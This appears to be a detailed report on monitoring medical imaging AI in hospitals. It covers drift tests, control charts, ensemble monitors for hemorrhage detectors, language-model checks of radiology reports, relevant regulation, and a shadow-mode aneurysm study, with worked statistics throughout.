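The most instructive failure took much longer to explain. Mayo had developed the blood-vessel model on images from conventional CT scanners, whose detectors measure the total energy of the X-rays that reach them. The hospital then introduced photon-counting scanners, which register individual X-ray photons and can produce much finer images. The model often returned no outline for images from the new scanners.

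Specialists reported the failures in tickets throughout 2024, but each case looked different and no pattern emerged. The monthly failure rate rose for much of the year while its running average stayed below 5 percent. A running average rises slowly when a new problem appears. For example, eleven months at 2 percent followed by one at 20 percent average only 3.5 percent.

At the 2024 annual review, the team compared all the failed runs with the successful ones and found that failures were far more common on the photon-counting scanners. But the model had worked on some series from those scanners. Further comparison showed that it failed on large image matrices (the grid of pixels in each slice) and thin slices, both of which the new scanners often produced. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has four times as many pixels as one of 512 by 512, and slices a third as thick triple the number of images,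 so the two together give the model twelve times as much data to process.

The team changed the routing rule to exclude series with a matrix larger than 512 by 512 or slices thinner than 0.5 millimeters. It also developed a new model for both types of scanner. The new rule keeps specialists from waiting for runs that would fail, although the old model still doesn't work on the excluded scans. The specialists' median turnaround time was 19 minutes when they had an AI outline to correct and 44 minutes when they started from scratch. Runs on the large images had often lasted more than 60 minutes before failing, longer than the manual work would have taken.

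Some of the 25-minute difference may be due to the scans, because those without an AI outline often had the most images to work through.

### Control charts and drift tests

A control chart plots a number over time with limits that it should rarely cross. If scans arrive independently at a steady average of m per week, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √m. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the mean:

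m ± 3√m

The blood-vessel model averages 159 runs a week, which gives limits of 159 ± 3 × 12.6, or about 121 to 197. A count of zero would be far outside them. By chance alone, a count would cross the limits in about 0.3 percent of weeks, so a hospital with 17 such charts would get a false alarm roughly every 22 weeks. Holidays and changes in demand make real counts vary more than chance alone would. Mayo calculates its limits for run counts from data recorded before the current calendar year.

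These charts work poorly for algorithms that seldom run. With an average of four runs a week, the lower limit is 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, so even a count of zero raises no alarm. The charts are also slow to detect a partial loss. If one of ten scanners stopped sending its images to the blood-vessel model, its weekly average would fall from 159 runs to 143, and the count would take about 29 weeks on average to fall below the lower limit.

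A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is faster because it adds up small deviations. Each week, the hospital could subtract the number of runs from 159, subtract another 8 to allow for ordinary variation, and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it became negative. With 143 runs a week, the total would grow by about 8 a week. If the alarm were set at 63, or five standard deviations, it would go off after about eight weeks.

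Mayo also compares the scanner settings and ages of recent patients with earlier data. Suppose the team examines the slice thickness of 100 earlier scans and 100 from this month:

| Slice thickness | Earlier scans | This month's scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mm | 0 | 30 |
| 0.6 mm | 40 | 30 |
| 1.0 mm | 60 | 40 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative shares. Up to 0.4 millimeters, the shares are 0 and 30 percent, and up to 0.6 millimeters they are 40 and 60 percent, so the largest gap is 30 percentage points. With 100 in each group, a gap above about 19 points would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, so the test signals a change.

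The chi-squared test compares the number of scans in each cell with the number expected if both groups had the same distribution. The test suits categories with no natural order, such as scanner models, but it also works here. The expected numbers are 15, 35 and 50 in each column. The test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all six cells, which gives 35.4, well above the 5 percent cut-off of 5.99 for a table of this size. When Mayo used the test to compare failure rates on photon-counting and conventional scanners, the result was 2,799.7, far above the cut-off of 3.84.

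Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the size of a change between two distributions. It is the mean distance of the two distributions from their average. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and here it is 0.17.

It is useful to measure the size of a change because significance tests flag even trivial changes when there are many scans. With 8,200 scans in each group, about one week's work for the body-composition algorithm, a gap of just over 2 percentage points between the groups' cumulative distributions is significant on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Mayo also uses a simpler alert for any value that has not appeared in the data before, such as a new scanner model. Such an alert would have caught the Scottish mammography upgrade on its first day if it had covered the machine's software version.

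### A normal run with a wrong result

Run counts and input tests can reveal missing results and unfamiliar scans, but they can't show whether a result is correct. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) tested a publicly available lung-nodule model on 21 CT scans with 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. The model found 57 nodules on the original scans, but only 33 when Soliman averaged neighboring slices to imitate 5-millimeter slices. It still completed its analysis, so a run count would have been normal.

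A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on slice thickness would have detected the change, but it would also have detected a change to 3 millimeters, at which the model still found 52 nodules. Simulated reductions in radiation dose had a similarly small effect. A hospital could use such experiments to decide which changes need an urgent response, though 21 scans are too few to set exact limits. The study is a single-author preprint, and its computer-averaged slices may not fully reproduce a real 5-millimeter scan.

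Someone who monitored only the inputs would have missed failures even on the original scans. The model found none of the ten nodules in one scan and neither of the two in another, where it confidently marked the wrong places. Some changes also don't alter the usual tags. For example, if technologists start a scan a few seconds later after injecting contrast dye, the arteries can look paler even though the scanner model and slice thickness are the same.

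Mayo can check three of its outlining algorithms more directly because it saves the specialists' corrected versions of their outlines. The Dice coefficient measures the agreement between two outlines as twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes. If the software outlines 90 milliliters, the specialist's version contains 100 and they share 85, the coefficient is 170/190, or 0.89. A fall in the coefficient over several months would suggest that the algorithm was getting worse, unless the specialists had changed how thoroughly they corrected its outlines.

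For most diagnostic software, nobody produces a reference answer for every scan. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that tracking accuracy directly is therefore better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

### Do drift tests predict lost accuracy?

Hospitals could run fewer audits if input tests reliably predicted a loss of accuracy. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined this with 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, the Ontario hospital group that had earlier tested a commercial product on 410 cases. Their drift test condensed each X-ray to 512 numbers, added a classifier's scores for 14 findings, and compared X-rays from different periods. It detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, although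 the classifier's average AUC barely changed.

The stable AUC is only partly reassuring because it was an average over 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19, and a program extracted the labels from radiology reports. In the study's other experiments, scores for individual findings changed more than the average did.

The drift test also needed many images. When Kore and colleagues added X-rays of men to a sample of 4,000, the test detected the change only once they made up 40 percent of the sample. It never detected the change in a sample of 500. The test was much more sensitive to added X-rays of young adults, for which 5 percent of a sample of 4,000 was enough. The researchers could not explain the difference.

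Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found an even weaker link between data shift and performance in microscope images of tissue. Images from two new hospitals differed greatly from the reference images on all four measures of shift. The model's AUC for detecting tumors fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. On one measure, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where the AUC rose. A measure based on the model's confidence followed its performance more closely.

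A network's output can also stay the same when its internal numbers change. In the earlier pneumothorax example, the score depended on 4 times the first number plus 3 times the second. Raising the first by 0.03 and lowering the second by 0.04 changes the total by 4 × 0.03 − 3 × 0.04 = 0, so the score stays the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made changes of this kind inside two chest X-ray networks. A drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, although no output had changed.

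They then altered X-rays in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or rotation. The test on internal numbers raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and a test on the outputs in 52 percent. The team measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. Using the shift in the average predicted probability to forecast how much this score would worsen gave less than half the error of a simple guess based on other alterations. Using the internal numbers did no better than the guess. But a measure based on the internal numbers was best at predicting losses in AUC, so a hospital has to decide which kind of error it wants to predict before choosing a monitor. The two networks had AUCs of only 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own minimum of 0.75. Two other networks with AUCs of about 0.77 gave the same result in the trials that left the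 outputs unchanged.

Input changes sometimes coincide with a loss of accuracy. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected a switch to another manufacturer's X-ray equipment, and the AUC also fell. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues that a monitor should also identify the type of shift, because changes in prevalence and image appearance need different corrections.

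Simulation may give better forecasts of how a classifier's performance will change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a program that alters existing chest X-rays to look as if they came from another scanner or patient group. Changes in a classifier's performance on the altered X-rays correlated strongly with changes on real ones (0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional measure). The method was less good at ranking the changes (a rank correlation of 0.49).

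A drift alarm is therefore a reason to check a sample of results, and it can also show that the sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. Suppose a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month to match their shares of its patients, and the software is wrong for 8 percent of men and 20 percent of women. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2 percent. If the shares reverse but the audit sample stays the same, the audit will still give 9.2 percent, but the true rate will be 18.8 percent. Kore and colleagues recommend drift tests partly for this reason.

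### A shared monitoring service in the NHS

Most hospitals lack the large team that Mayo has for this work. The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) is a commercial platform that analyzes images inside each hospital and shares only summary figures. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested it on old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts, with software from two vendors. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

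At the first trust, FAMOS marked 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and the team attributed 90 percent of these to real problems such as poor positioning, medical devices or artifacts. The count of 78 is a poor measure of image quality, because the cut-off was near the 90th percentile and FAMOS would mark almost a tenth of any similar collection. The team also doesn't report how many of the other 820 X-rays had the same problems.

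FAMOS used CUSUM charts to check whether the software had started reporting a finding more or less often. It estimated the probability p of a positive result from each patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, a chart of this type keeps a running total, adding log(2/(1 + p)) for each positive result and subtracting log(1 + p) for each negative one. If p is 0.1, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total then tends to fall if the software flags 10 percent of patients and to rise if the odds double, which means it flags 18 percent.

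The charts signaled a change for three findings with one vendor's software and one finding with the other's. Neither vendor had updated its product. Each chart had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the team ran one in each direction for every finding, so some of the four signals may be false alarms.

The platform also recorded how often human readers accepted the software's results. At the second trust, the estimated rate rose from about 70 percent to just over 80 percent in ten sessions. This could be automation bias, or the readers could have learned that the software was usually right. The study had no reference standard to distinguish between these explanations. The team could not analyze the images or software results from the second trust because the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days.

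### An open platform in Canada

PACS-AI is free software that a hospital can run on its own computers. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report that six hospitals have installed it. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that analyze X-ray videos of the heart's arteries completed 515 of the 607 jobs they received in June and July 2026. The other 92 all failed because the study contained no series of the type the model needed. The worklist shows why a model didn't run, so a doctor is less likely to mistake a missing result for a normal one.

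Clinicians rated 638 results over 13 weeks, 78 percent of them positively. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the model had missed an important finding. These ratings can reveal errors that Mayo's run counts would not, but they covered only 15 percent of all results. Clinicians were also more likely to review results that the software had flagged or that conflicted with other evidence, so the 78 percent is not an estimate of accuracy.

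Kadoury and colleagues found that the same model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. They now supply each model with ten test examinations, and a hospital has to reproduce the expected results before using the model. The test can detect a change in the computing environment even when the scans are the same. New models then run in shadow mode before anyone relies on them.

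### Who has to monitor

The European Union's AI Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires their manufacturers to design them for human oversight and monitor them after sale. Under Article 26, hospitals that use these devices must monitor their operation according to the manufacturer's instructions, keep their automatic logs, and assign trained and competent people to oversee them.

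These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original date was August 2, 2027, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. Systems already on the market by the new date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities. Hospitals already have a weaker duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the law sets no level that each employee must reach.

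The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

In the United States, the FDA places most of the responsibility on manufacturers. It can order a company to study certain devices after they are sold. A manufacturer can also avoid needing a new authorization for each future update by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the updates and how the company will test them. The agency's principles for good machine-learning practice recommend monitoring models in use, but they are not binding on hospitals.

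Guidance for radiologists goes further, though it is voluntary. Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement in 2024. Cook and colleagues say that Mayo's checks follow many of its suggestions, including monitoring for drift in scanner settings. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions still use AI without a sustainable monitoring system. It recommends that someone be clearly responsible for each tool and that hospitals define "stop rules" in advance. With a fixed limit on the monthly failure rate, the Mayo team might have found the photon-counting problem before the annual review.

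## Checking a purchased brain-hemorrhage detector scan by scan

Mayo's staff wrote the 17 algorithms they monitor, so they can inspect and replace one that fails. A hospital that buys a hemorrhage detector usually can't, because the manufacturer doesn't share the weights or training data. Often the hospital sees only whether the software flagged a scan, not the underlying score. The hospital also learns late whether a result was right. A radiologist's report may arrive within the hour, but it can be wrong too, and a small hemorrhage that both the software and the radiologist miss may never be found.

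Researchers have several ways to estimate the uncertainty of a network's output for a single scan. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, runs the scan through the network many times, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and measures how much the score varies. These methods need access to the network's internals or its training data. A manufacturer can build a confidence score into the product, as Siemens did in the prototype that Tombach and colleagues tested, but the hospital then relies on the product's own score to detect its errors.

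### Five networks and one product

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) describe the Ensembled Monitoring Model, a monitor that needs only the product's yes-or-no result. The peer-reviewed version appeared in npj Digital Medicine on October 16, 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*.

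The monitor consists of five convolutional networks with different designs. The team trained all five on the same 18,370 head CTs, from a public 2019 competition, to detect hemorrhages. Each network analyzes a new scan in parallel with the product and gives its own yes or no on whether there is a hemorrhage. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the product and converts the count into a confidence level relative to the product's usual accuracy.

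| Networks that agree with the product | Confidence if the product flagged the scan | Confidence if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Increased | Increased |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

Suppose the product flags a scan and three of the five networks also detect a hemorrhage. Agreement is 60 percent, so the radiologist should trust the flag about as much as any other. If only two did, agreement would be 40 percent, and the radiologist should set the flag aside and read the scan as if there were no software. When the product doesn't flag a scan, the monitor gives a warning only if all five networks detect a hemorrhage, so it gives none when three do, even though they are a majority. A looser rule would catch more missed hemorrhages but would also trigger warnings on many more correct negatives, which are the most common result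 in most departments.

### Errors caught and false warnings

The team tested the monitor on 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a hemorrhage. The detector it checked was an FDA-cleared product that the paper does not name.

| Product's result | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Hemorrhage, flagged | 632 | 151 |
| No hemorrhage, not flagged | 847 | 697 |
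| No hemorrhage, flagged | 21 | 39 |
| Hemorrhage, not flagged | 117 | 415 |

The product caught only 783 of the 1,315 hemorrhages (60 percent), with a specificity of 96 percent. All five networks agreed with it on 1,617 scans, and 138 of those results were wrong. Stanford Medicine describes this as a failure in a small minority of cases, about 4 percent, which is a share of all scans. The same 138 scans account for 23 percent of the product's 592 errors, and in each of them the monitor indicated that the radiologist should be more confident in the wrong result.

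Agreement was highest on scans with large hemorrhages. In a subset of 281 scans that the team annotated in detail, blood volume was by far the best predictor of agreement on scans with a hemorrhage. On scans without one, brain volume, the patient's age and head rotation mattered most, and tumors or calcium deposits that resembled blood reduced agreement.

To estimate the benefit, the researchers resampled the scans to simulate three levels of prevalence and assumed that radiologists would correct every error among the scans with decreased confidence. For scans that the product had flagged, accuracy rose by 4.7 percent at a prevalence of 30 percent, by 11 percent at 15 and by 38 percent at 5. The rates of false warnings (warnings about correct results) were 0.89, 0.45 and 0.14 percent, in the same order. For unflagged scans, accuracy rose by 3.4, 1.4 and 0.41 percent, and the rates of false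 warnings were 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4 percent.

The 38 percent is a relative gain. At a prevalence of 5 percent, about 46 percent of this product's flags are correct, and the warnings would raise that to about 63 percent. The gains and the false-warning rates also seem to have different denominators. The gains are relative to the number of correct results among flagged or unflagged scans, while the false-warning rates match the other published figures only if they are shares of all scans. Converting both into counts makes them comparable.

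| Per 10,000 scans | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| False flags questioned | 113 of 355 | 84 of 262 |
| Correct flags questioned | 14 of 298 | 89 of 1,786 |
| Missed hemorrhages questioned | 38 of 202 | 229 of 1,214 |
| Correct negatives questioned | 140 of 9,145 | 110 of 6,738 |

At both 5 and 30 percent prevalence, the monitor catches about a third of the false flags and a fifth of the missed hemorrhages. Fang and colleagues conclude that, for flagged scans, the benefit of catching false flags outweighs the false warnings at every prevalence. These counts make that clear at 5 percent but not at 30 percent, where the monitor questions slightly more correct flags than false ones.

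For unflagged scans, they see a net benefit only at 30 percent. This comparison gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a missed hemorrhage. At 5 percent, radiologists would review 178 scans to find 38 missed hemorrhages, or fewer than 5 scans for each, compared with 18 to 24 for the Siemens prototype. Many doctors would accept five reviews per hemorrhage found, though the Stanford figure is low partly because the product missed so many hemorrhages. In triage, the warning helps only with hemorrhages the radiologist would otherwise have overlooked or reached late.

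It is also unclear which departments have a higher prevalence of hemorrhage. Stanford Medicine's summary links it to emergency departments, but the hospital's count of 8,935 scans from 2024 found hemorrhages in 35 percent of inpatients, 9 percent of outpatients and 6.5 percent of emergency patients. On those figures, warnings about unflagged scans would be most efficient for inpatients.

### When all five networks miss the same hemorrhage

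Five matching votes would be very strong evidence if the networks' errors were independent. Suppose a product leaves 10,000 scans unflagged, 200 of which contain a hemorrhage. Each of the five networks misses 20 percent of these hemorrhages and wrongly answers yes on 10 percent of the other scans. With independent errors, all five would on average miss the same 0.06 hemorrhages (200 × 0.2⁵) and correctly answer no on 5,787 of the other scans (9,800 × 0.9⁵). A scan with five no votes would then have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of containing a hemorrhage.

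Now suppose that 20 of the 200 hemorrhages are thin layers that were rare in the shared training data or often missed in its labels, so none of the networks can detect them. Each network misses 11 percent of the other 180, so its overall miss rate is still 20 percent. But all five now miss those 20 hemorrhages, and the chance that a scan shows a hemorrhage when all five find none rises to 20 in 5,807, or about 1 in 290.

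The Stanford results look much more like the second case. At a prevalence of 5 percent, about 2.2 percent of the scans that the product leaves unflagged contain a hemorrhage. Among those that all five networks also leave unflagged, about 0.9 percent, or 1 in 114, still do. The networks' errors are also closely linked on the 532 hemorrhages that the product missed. All five networks missed 117 of them, and the published gains imply that all five caught about 100. If each network had an independent 50 percent chance of catching each hemorrhage, both numbers would be about 17.

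The networks were trained on the same scans, so they can make the same errors, and the product may share some of these errors if it was trained on those scans too. Fang and colleagues do not know whether its manufacturer used the competition scans. In a second test, they avoided this overlap by training an open-source detector on half of the competition scans and the monitor on the other half. The detector and monitor can still share some errors, because both halves came from the same collection with the same labeling rules, and a very faint hemorrhage is hard for any network to detect.

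Adding more networks of the same kind would probably not help much, since performance on one of the team's two measures of error detection stopped improving after four. Training on scans and labels from other hospitals might do more to break the link. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same monitor, also reports that it worked less well for some gender, age and racial groups, probably because the training data included too few patients from those groups or differed from the test data.

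A newer Stanford method measures how unusual a scan is instead of counting votes. A foundation model trained on the hospital's own scans and reports converts each scan into a list of numbers, and a program measures how far that list is from the lists for scans that the product correctly left unflagged. An unflagged scan that is unusually far away gets a warning. Carey, in *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, reports that a commercial detector missed 206 of 567 hemorrhages, a sensitivity of 64 percent, and that the warnings could raise its sensitivity to 75 or 81 percent. Carey describes the increase in false positives only as moderate.

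### Comparing the product with the radiologist's report

The other approach checks the detector against the radiologist's finished report. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, an October 2025 preprint, Flanders, Peng and colleagues used language models to read the reports on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. A detector from Viz.ai had flagged 1,469 of the scans. Once a day, a script collected the new reports, extracted the impression (the radiologist's short conclusion) and asked eight open language models whether it described an acute hemorrhage inside the skull. If at least four answered yes, the system counted the report as positive and compared it with the detector's result. The team later added GPT-4o as a ninth model.

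Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the impressions, mostly ones where the language models' consensus and the product disagreed. They could not classify 236 (14 percent) because the wording was ambiguous or incomplete, for example "no change". On the remaining 1,490, the best open model, Llama 3.3, missed 15 percent of the reported hemorrhages and wrongly found hemorrhages in 28 percent of the negative reports. GPT-4o missed 25 percent and wrongly found hemorrhages in 19 percent of the negative reports. The consensus of eight models missed 12 percent but wrongly found hemorrhages in 63 percent of the negative reports. A common mistake was to count a scalp bruise as a hemorrhage inside the skull.

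These rates exaggerate the problem because the radiologists deliberately checked the disputed reports. But the choice of language models also affected the results for the full set. The product's apparent sensitivity was 46 percent with the consensus of eight as the reference standard and 53 percent with the three best models. Its PPV ranged from 59 to 74 percent. These figures imply that the different combinations of models found between about 1,700 and 2,400 hemorrhages in the same reports. If a hospital switched language models, the product's measured performance could therefore change even if the product stayed the same.

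Flanders and colleagues recommend using a group of models rather than a single one, partly because the groups' readings matched the product's results more closely than GPT-4o's did. This is weak support, because matching the product more closely does not show that a model read the reports correctly.

A language model can do much better with a carefully tested prompt and a random sample. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 American radiology practices. Aidoc's detector had flagged 13,569 of them, and radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged scans. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had misread one of the reports for these 200 scans, which described an old collection of fluid and blood indirectly.

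The product and the reports agreed on only 60 percent of these scans. For the rest, the percentages in Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* correspond to about 72 false alarms by the product, 1 misread report and 7 hemorrhages that the product found and the radiologists missed. Monitoring that treated the reports as correct would have counted those seven as false alarms. The odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others, and artifacts multiplied the odds by almost four. Both estimates are imprecise because the review covered only 200 scans.

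Neither study gives a price. According to Carey, the paper on ChatGPT suggested that the cost would be minimal compared with manual review, and open models can run on a hospital's own computers. The American College of Radiology (ACR) sells a similar service, a registry called Assess-AI that compares a hospital's products with its reports and with results from other hospitals. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list fees of $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus $500 for registration. ACR says the registry also covers pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax and several other findings.

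### Hemorrhages missed by both

If a report doesn't mention a hemorrhage and the product doesn't flag one, this method counts the scan as a correct negative. Suppose 10,000 scans include 500 hemorrhages. The product catches 400 and misses 100. The radiologists miss 40, of which the product catches 10 and misses 30, so the method counts those 30 as correct negatives.

The reports mention 460 hemorrhages, and the product flagged 390 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 390/460, or 85 percent. Its true sensitivity is 80 percent. The 30 hemorrhages that everyone missed were counted as correct negatives, and the 10 that only the product caught were counted as false alarms.

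Automation bias makes the product look even better. In both studies, the radiologists worked with the product's results. Suppose that seeing no flag leads them to overlook another 20 of the hemorrhages that the product missed. Only 440 hemorrhages now appear in the reports, so the product's measured sensitivity rises to 390/440, or 89 percent, even though the software has not improved and more patients have hemorrhages that both it and the radiologists missed.

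The method also fails if no radiologist writes a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals then cannot do their usual audits of disagreements between the software and the radiologist.

### Watching the flag rate

The simplest method, which needs no extra networks or reports, is to count the scans that the product flags each day or week and look for a change. This would have clearly revealed the mammography upgrade in Scotland, which roughly tripled the recall rate.

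But the number of flags can stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose a product flags 60 of 1,000 scans, 50 of them correctly. After the hospital installs a new scanner, the product still flags 60, but only 35 correctly. The share of scans flagged can also change when the software is working properly, for example because the hospital has opened a stroke unit and now scans more patients with hemorrhages.

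Companies that serve many hospitals can also miss a change at one of them if they pool the results. Suppose four hospitals each scan 100 patients a week and the product normally flags 10 percent of them. If the rate at one hospital doubles to 20 percent, it is 3.3 standard errors above normal for a sample of 100 and would stand out. The pooled rate rises only to 12.5 percent, or 1.7 standard errors above normal, which could easily be chance.

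Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, measured this effect in a simulation. Their model uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumor before surgery. They divided its predictions among four simulated hospitals, replaced some of the predictions with random values to imitate drift, and used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare each batch with a reference set.

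| Monitoring method | Batches with drift detected | Batches without drift correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals pooled | 55% | 93% |
| Each hospital, compared with the shared reference set | 90% | 65% |
| Each hospital, compared with its own reference set | 86% | 86% |
| Each hospital, with a reference set that adapts over time | 82% | 79% |

Monitoring each hospital separately against its own reference set gave the best balance. A new customer has no such set, so the adaptive version starts with the shared set and gradually mixes in local predictions when it detects no drift. Even the best method raised an alarm for 14 percent of the normal batches. With four hospitals, at least one would get a false alarm in about 45 percent of rounds if the errors were independent. The results are based on only 300 test cases, and random values only crudely imitate how a new scanner changes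 a model's output.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works best with the model's full range of scores. If a hemorrhage detector gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, the test can compare only how often the detector flags a scan.

### A prototype that retrains the model

*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system in which a language model, GPT-4.1, directs programs that try to repair an image classifier when its performance falls. One program tests the classifier on new scans, another compares the results with earlier ones, and a third retrains the classifier if any measure has dropped by more than 5 percent.

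The researchers used it on 18 classifiers for brain tumors, COVID-19, lung nodules, pneumonia and enlarged hearts. Eight crossed the 5 percent limit. One that detected enlarged hearts had lost 40.6 percent of its recall (sensitivity) for one of its two classes. Retraining, which took five minutes on average, brought the results to within about 2 percent of their original values.

Only the heart data were split by time. For the other four collections, the "new" scans were a random part of the same data, so those experiments could not test the response to a real change in scanners or patients. Results will often cross a 5 percent limit by chance. If a classifier's true sensitivity is 90 percent and each test set has 100 diseased scans, the second result will be at least 4.5 points lower than the first about 14 percent of the time. ReclAIm checks several measures for each class, which makes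 a chance crossing more likely.

A hospital cannot use such a system to retrain a purchased hemorrhage detector, because it doesn't have the detector's weights. The manufacturer could, within the limits of its authorization, but it would need correct labels for the new scans. Tzanis and Klontzas suggest extracting them from radiology reports. Every scan with a hemorrhage that the radiologists missed would then enter the training data labeled as healthy, and the retrained detector would be more likely to miss similar hemorrhages. Retraining can also make a network worse on the older kinds of scan. ReclAIm limits how much the weights can change to guard against this, but the study did not test whether the limit works.

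### Which failures each method would catch

The methods differ in what they can detect and how soon. No study has compared them on the same failures, so the entries in the table are judgments based on how each method works.

| Failure | Votes of five networks | Radiologists' reports | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact mistaken for blood | Often, if the networks react differently | Yes, if the radiologist recognizes it | Only if many scans are affected |
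| Grey-zone hemorrhage | Sometimes | Only if the radiologist reports it | No |
| Disease outside the intended use | No, except by accident | Only if someone asks about it | No |
| New scanner | Perhaps | Yes, after enough reports | Yes, if the number of flags changes |

Of the three, only the votes can warn a radiologist before the report is finished. They depend on the networks and the product making different errors. Agreement would stay high if a new scanner made all of them miss the same hemorrhages, but it would fall if the scanner affected them differently, so Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time.

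These checks most easily miss large abnormalities that the product isn't intended to detect. On a scan with a brain tumor and no hemorrhage, the product and all five networks can correctly detect no hemorrhage, as can a language model that checks the report only for hemorrhage. The networks might disagree about a tumor as dense as fresh blood, but only because some mistook it for a hemorrhage. A hospital can partly address this problem by having the language model also list other urgent findings in the reports on unflagged scans. The hospital would then know how often unflagged scans showed serious disease.

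Finding a hemorrhage that the product, the networks and the radiologist all missed requires a second radiologist to re-read a random sample of the scans that all of them called negative, without seeing the earlier results. If 1 in 500 of those scans contained a hemorrhage, the second radiologist would have to read about 1,500 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

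## Radiologists and software reading the same brain scans for aneurysms

Researchers at Northwell Health, a large hospital group in New York, ran an Aidoc program that looks for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the weakened wall of an artery. The program ran in shadow mode, meaning the radiologists never saw its output, so their reports showed what they found without its help. About 3 to 4 percent of people have a brain aneurysm, according to the review *Artificial intelligence-based biomarkers for the diagnosis and treatment of neurological conditions*. Many never cause symptoms, but a burst aneurysm bleeds into the space around the brain, and 44 percent of these hemorrhages are fatal.

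The program analyzed 3,856 CT angiograms, which are CT scans taken after an injection of contrast dye that brightens the arteries. Radiologists read the same scans as part of their normal work. Where the two disagreed, independent neuroradiologists reviewed the images and decided which was right, Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*. The Journal of the American College of Radiology published the results in September 2026.

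### Rebuilding the counts

The software alone found 55 real aneurysms and raised 46 false alarms, and the radiologists alone found 30 real aneurysms. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 84.6 percent for the software and 71.8 percent for the radiologists. If b is the number of aneurysms that both found, then

(b + 55)/(b + 55 + 30) = 0.846

and b is about 110. The radiologists' PPV was 92.7 percent, so their 140 correct findings came with 11 false ones. These numbers are enough to fill in the whole table.

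| | Radiologist reported an aneurysm | Radiologist reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 110 | 101 (55 real, 46 false) | 211 |
| Software did not flag | 41 (30 real, 11 false) | 3,604 | 3,645 |
| Total | 151 | 3,705 | 3,856 |

Of the 195 known aneurysms, the software found 165 and the radiologists found 140. The software found 55 that the radiologists had missed, which gives the published gain of 39 percent (55/140), or one more aneurysm for every 70 scans. Of the software's 211 detections, 165 were aneurysms, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 78.2 percent.

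The radiologists and the software agreed on more than 96 percent of the scans, but on nearly all of those, neither reported an aneurysm. At least one of them reported an aneurysm on 252 scans, and they agreed on only 110 of these (44 percent).

RapidAI's software also found a substantial number of aneurysms that radiologists had missed, according to AuntMinnie's *AANS* (2025). Researchers at Stony Brook University examined 11,694 CT angiograms from 2020 to 2024. The radiologists, the software or both had flagged a possible aneurysm on 1,206 of them.

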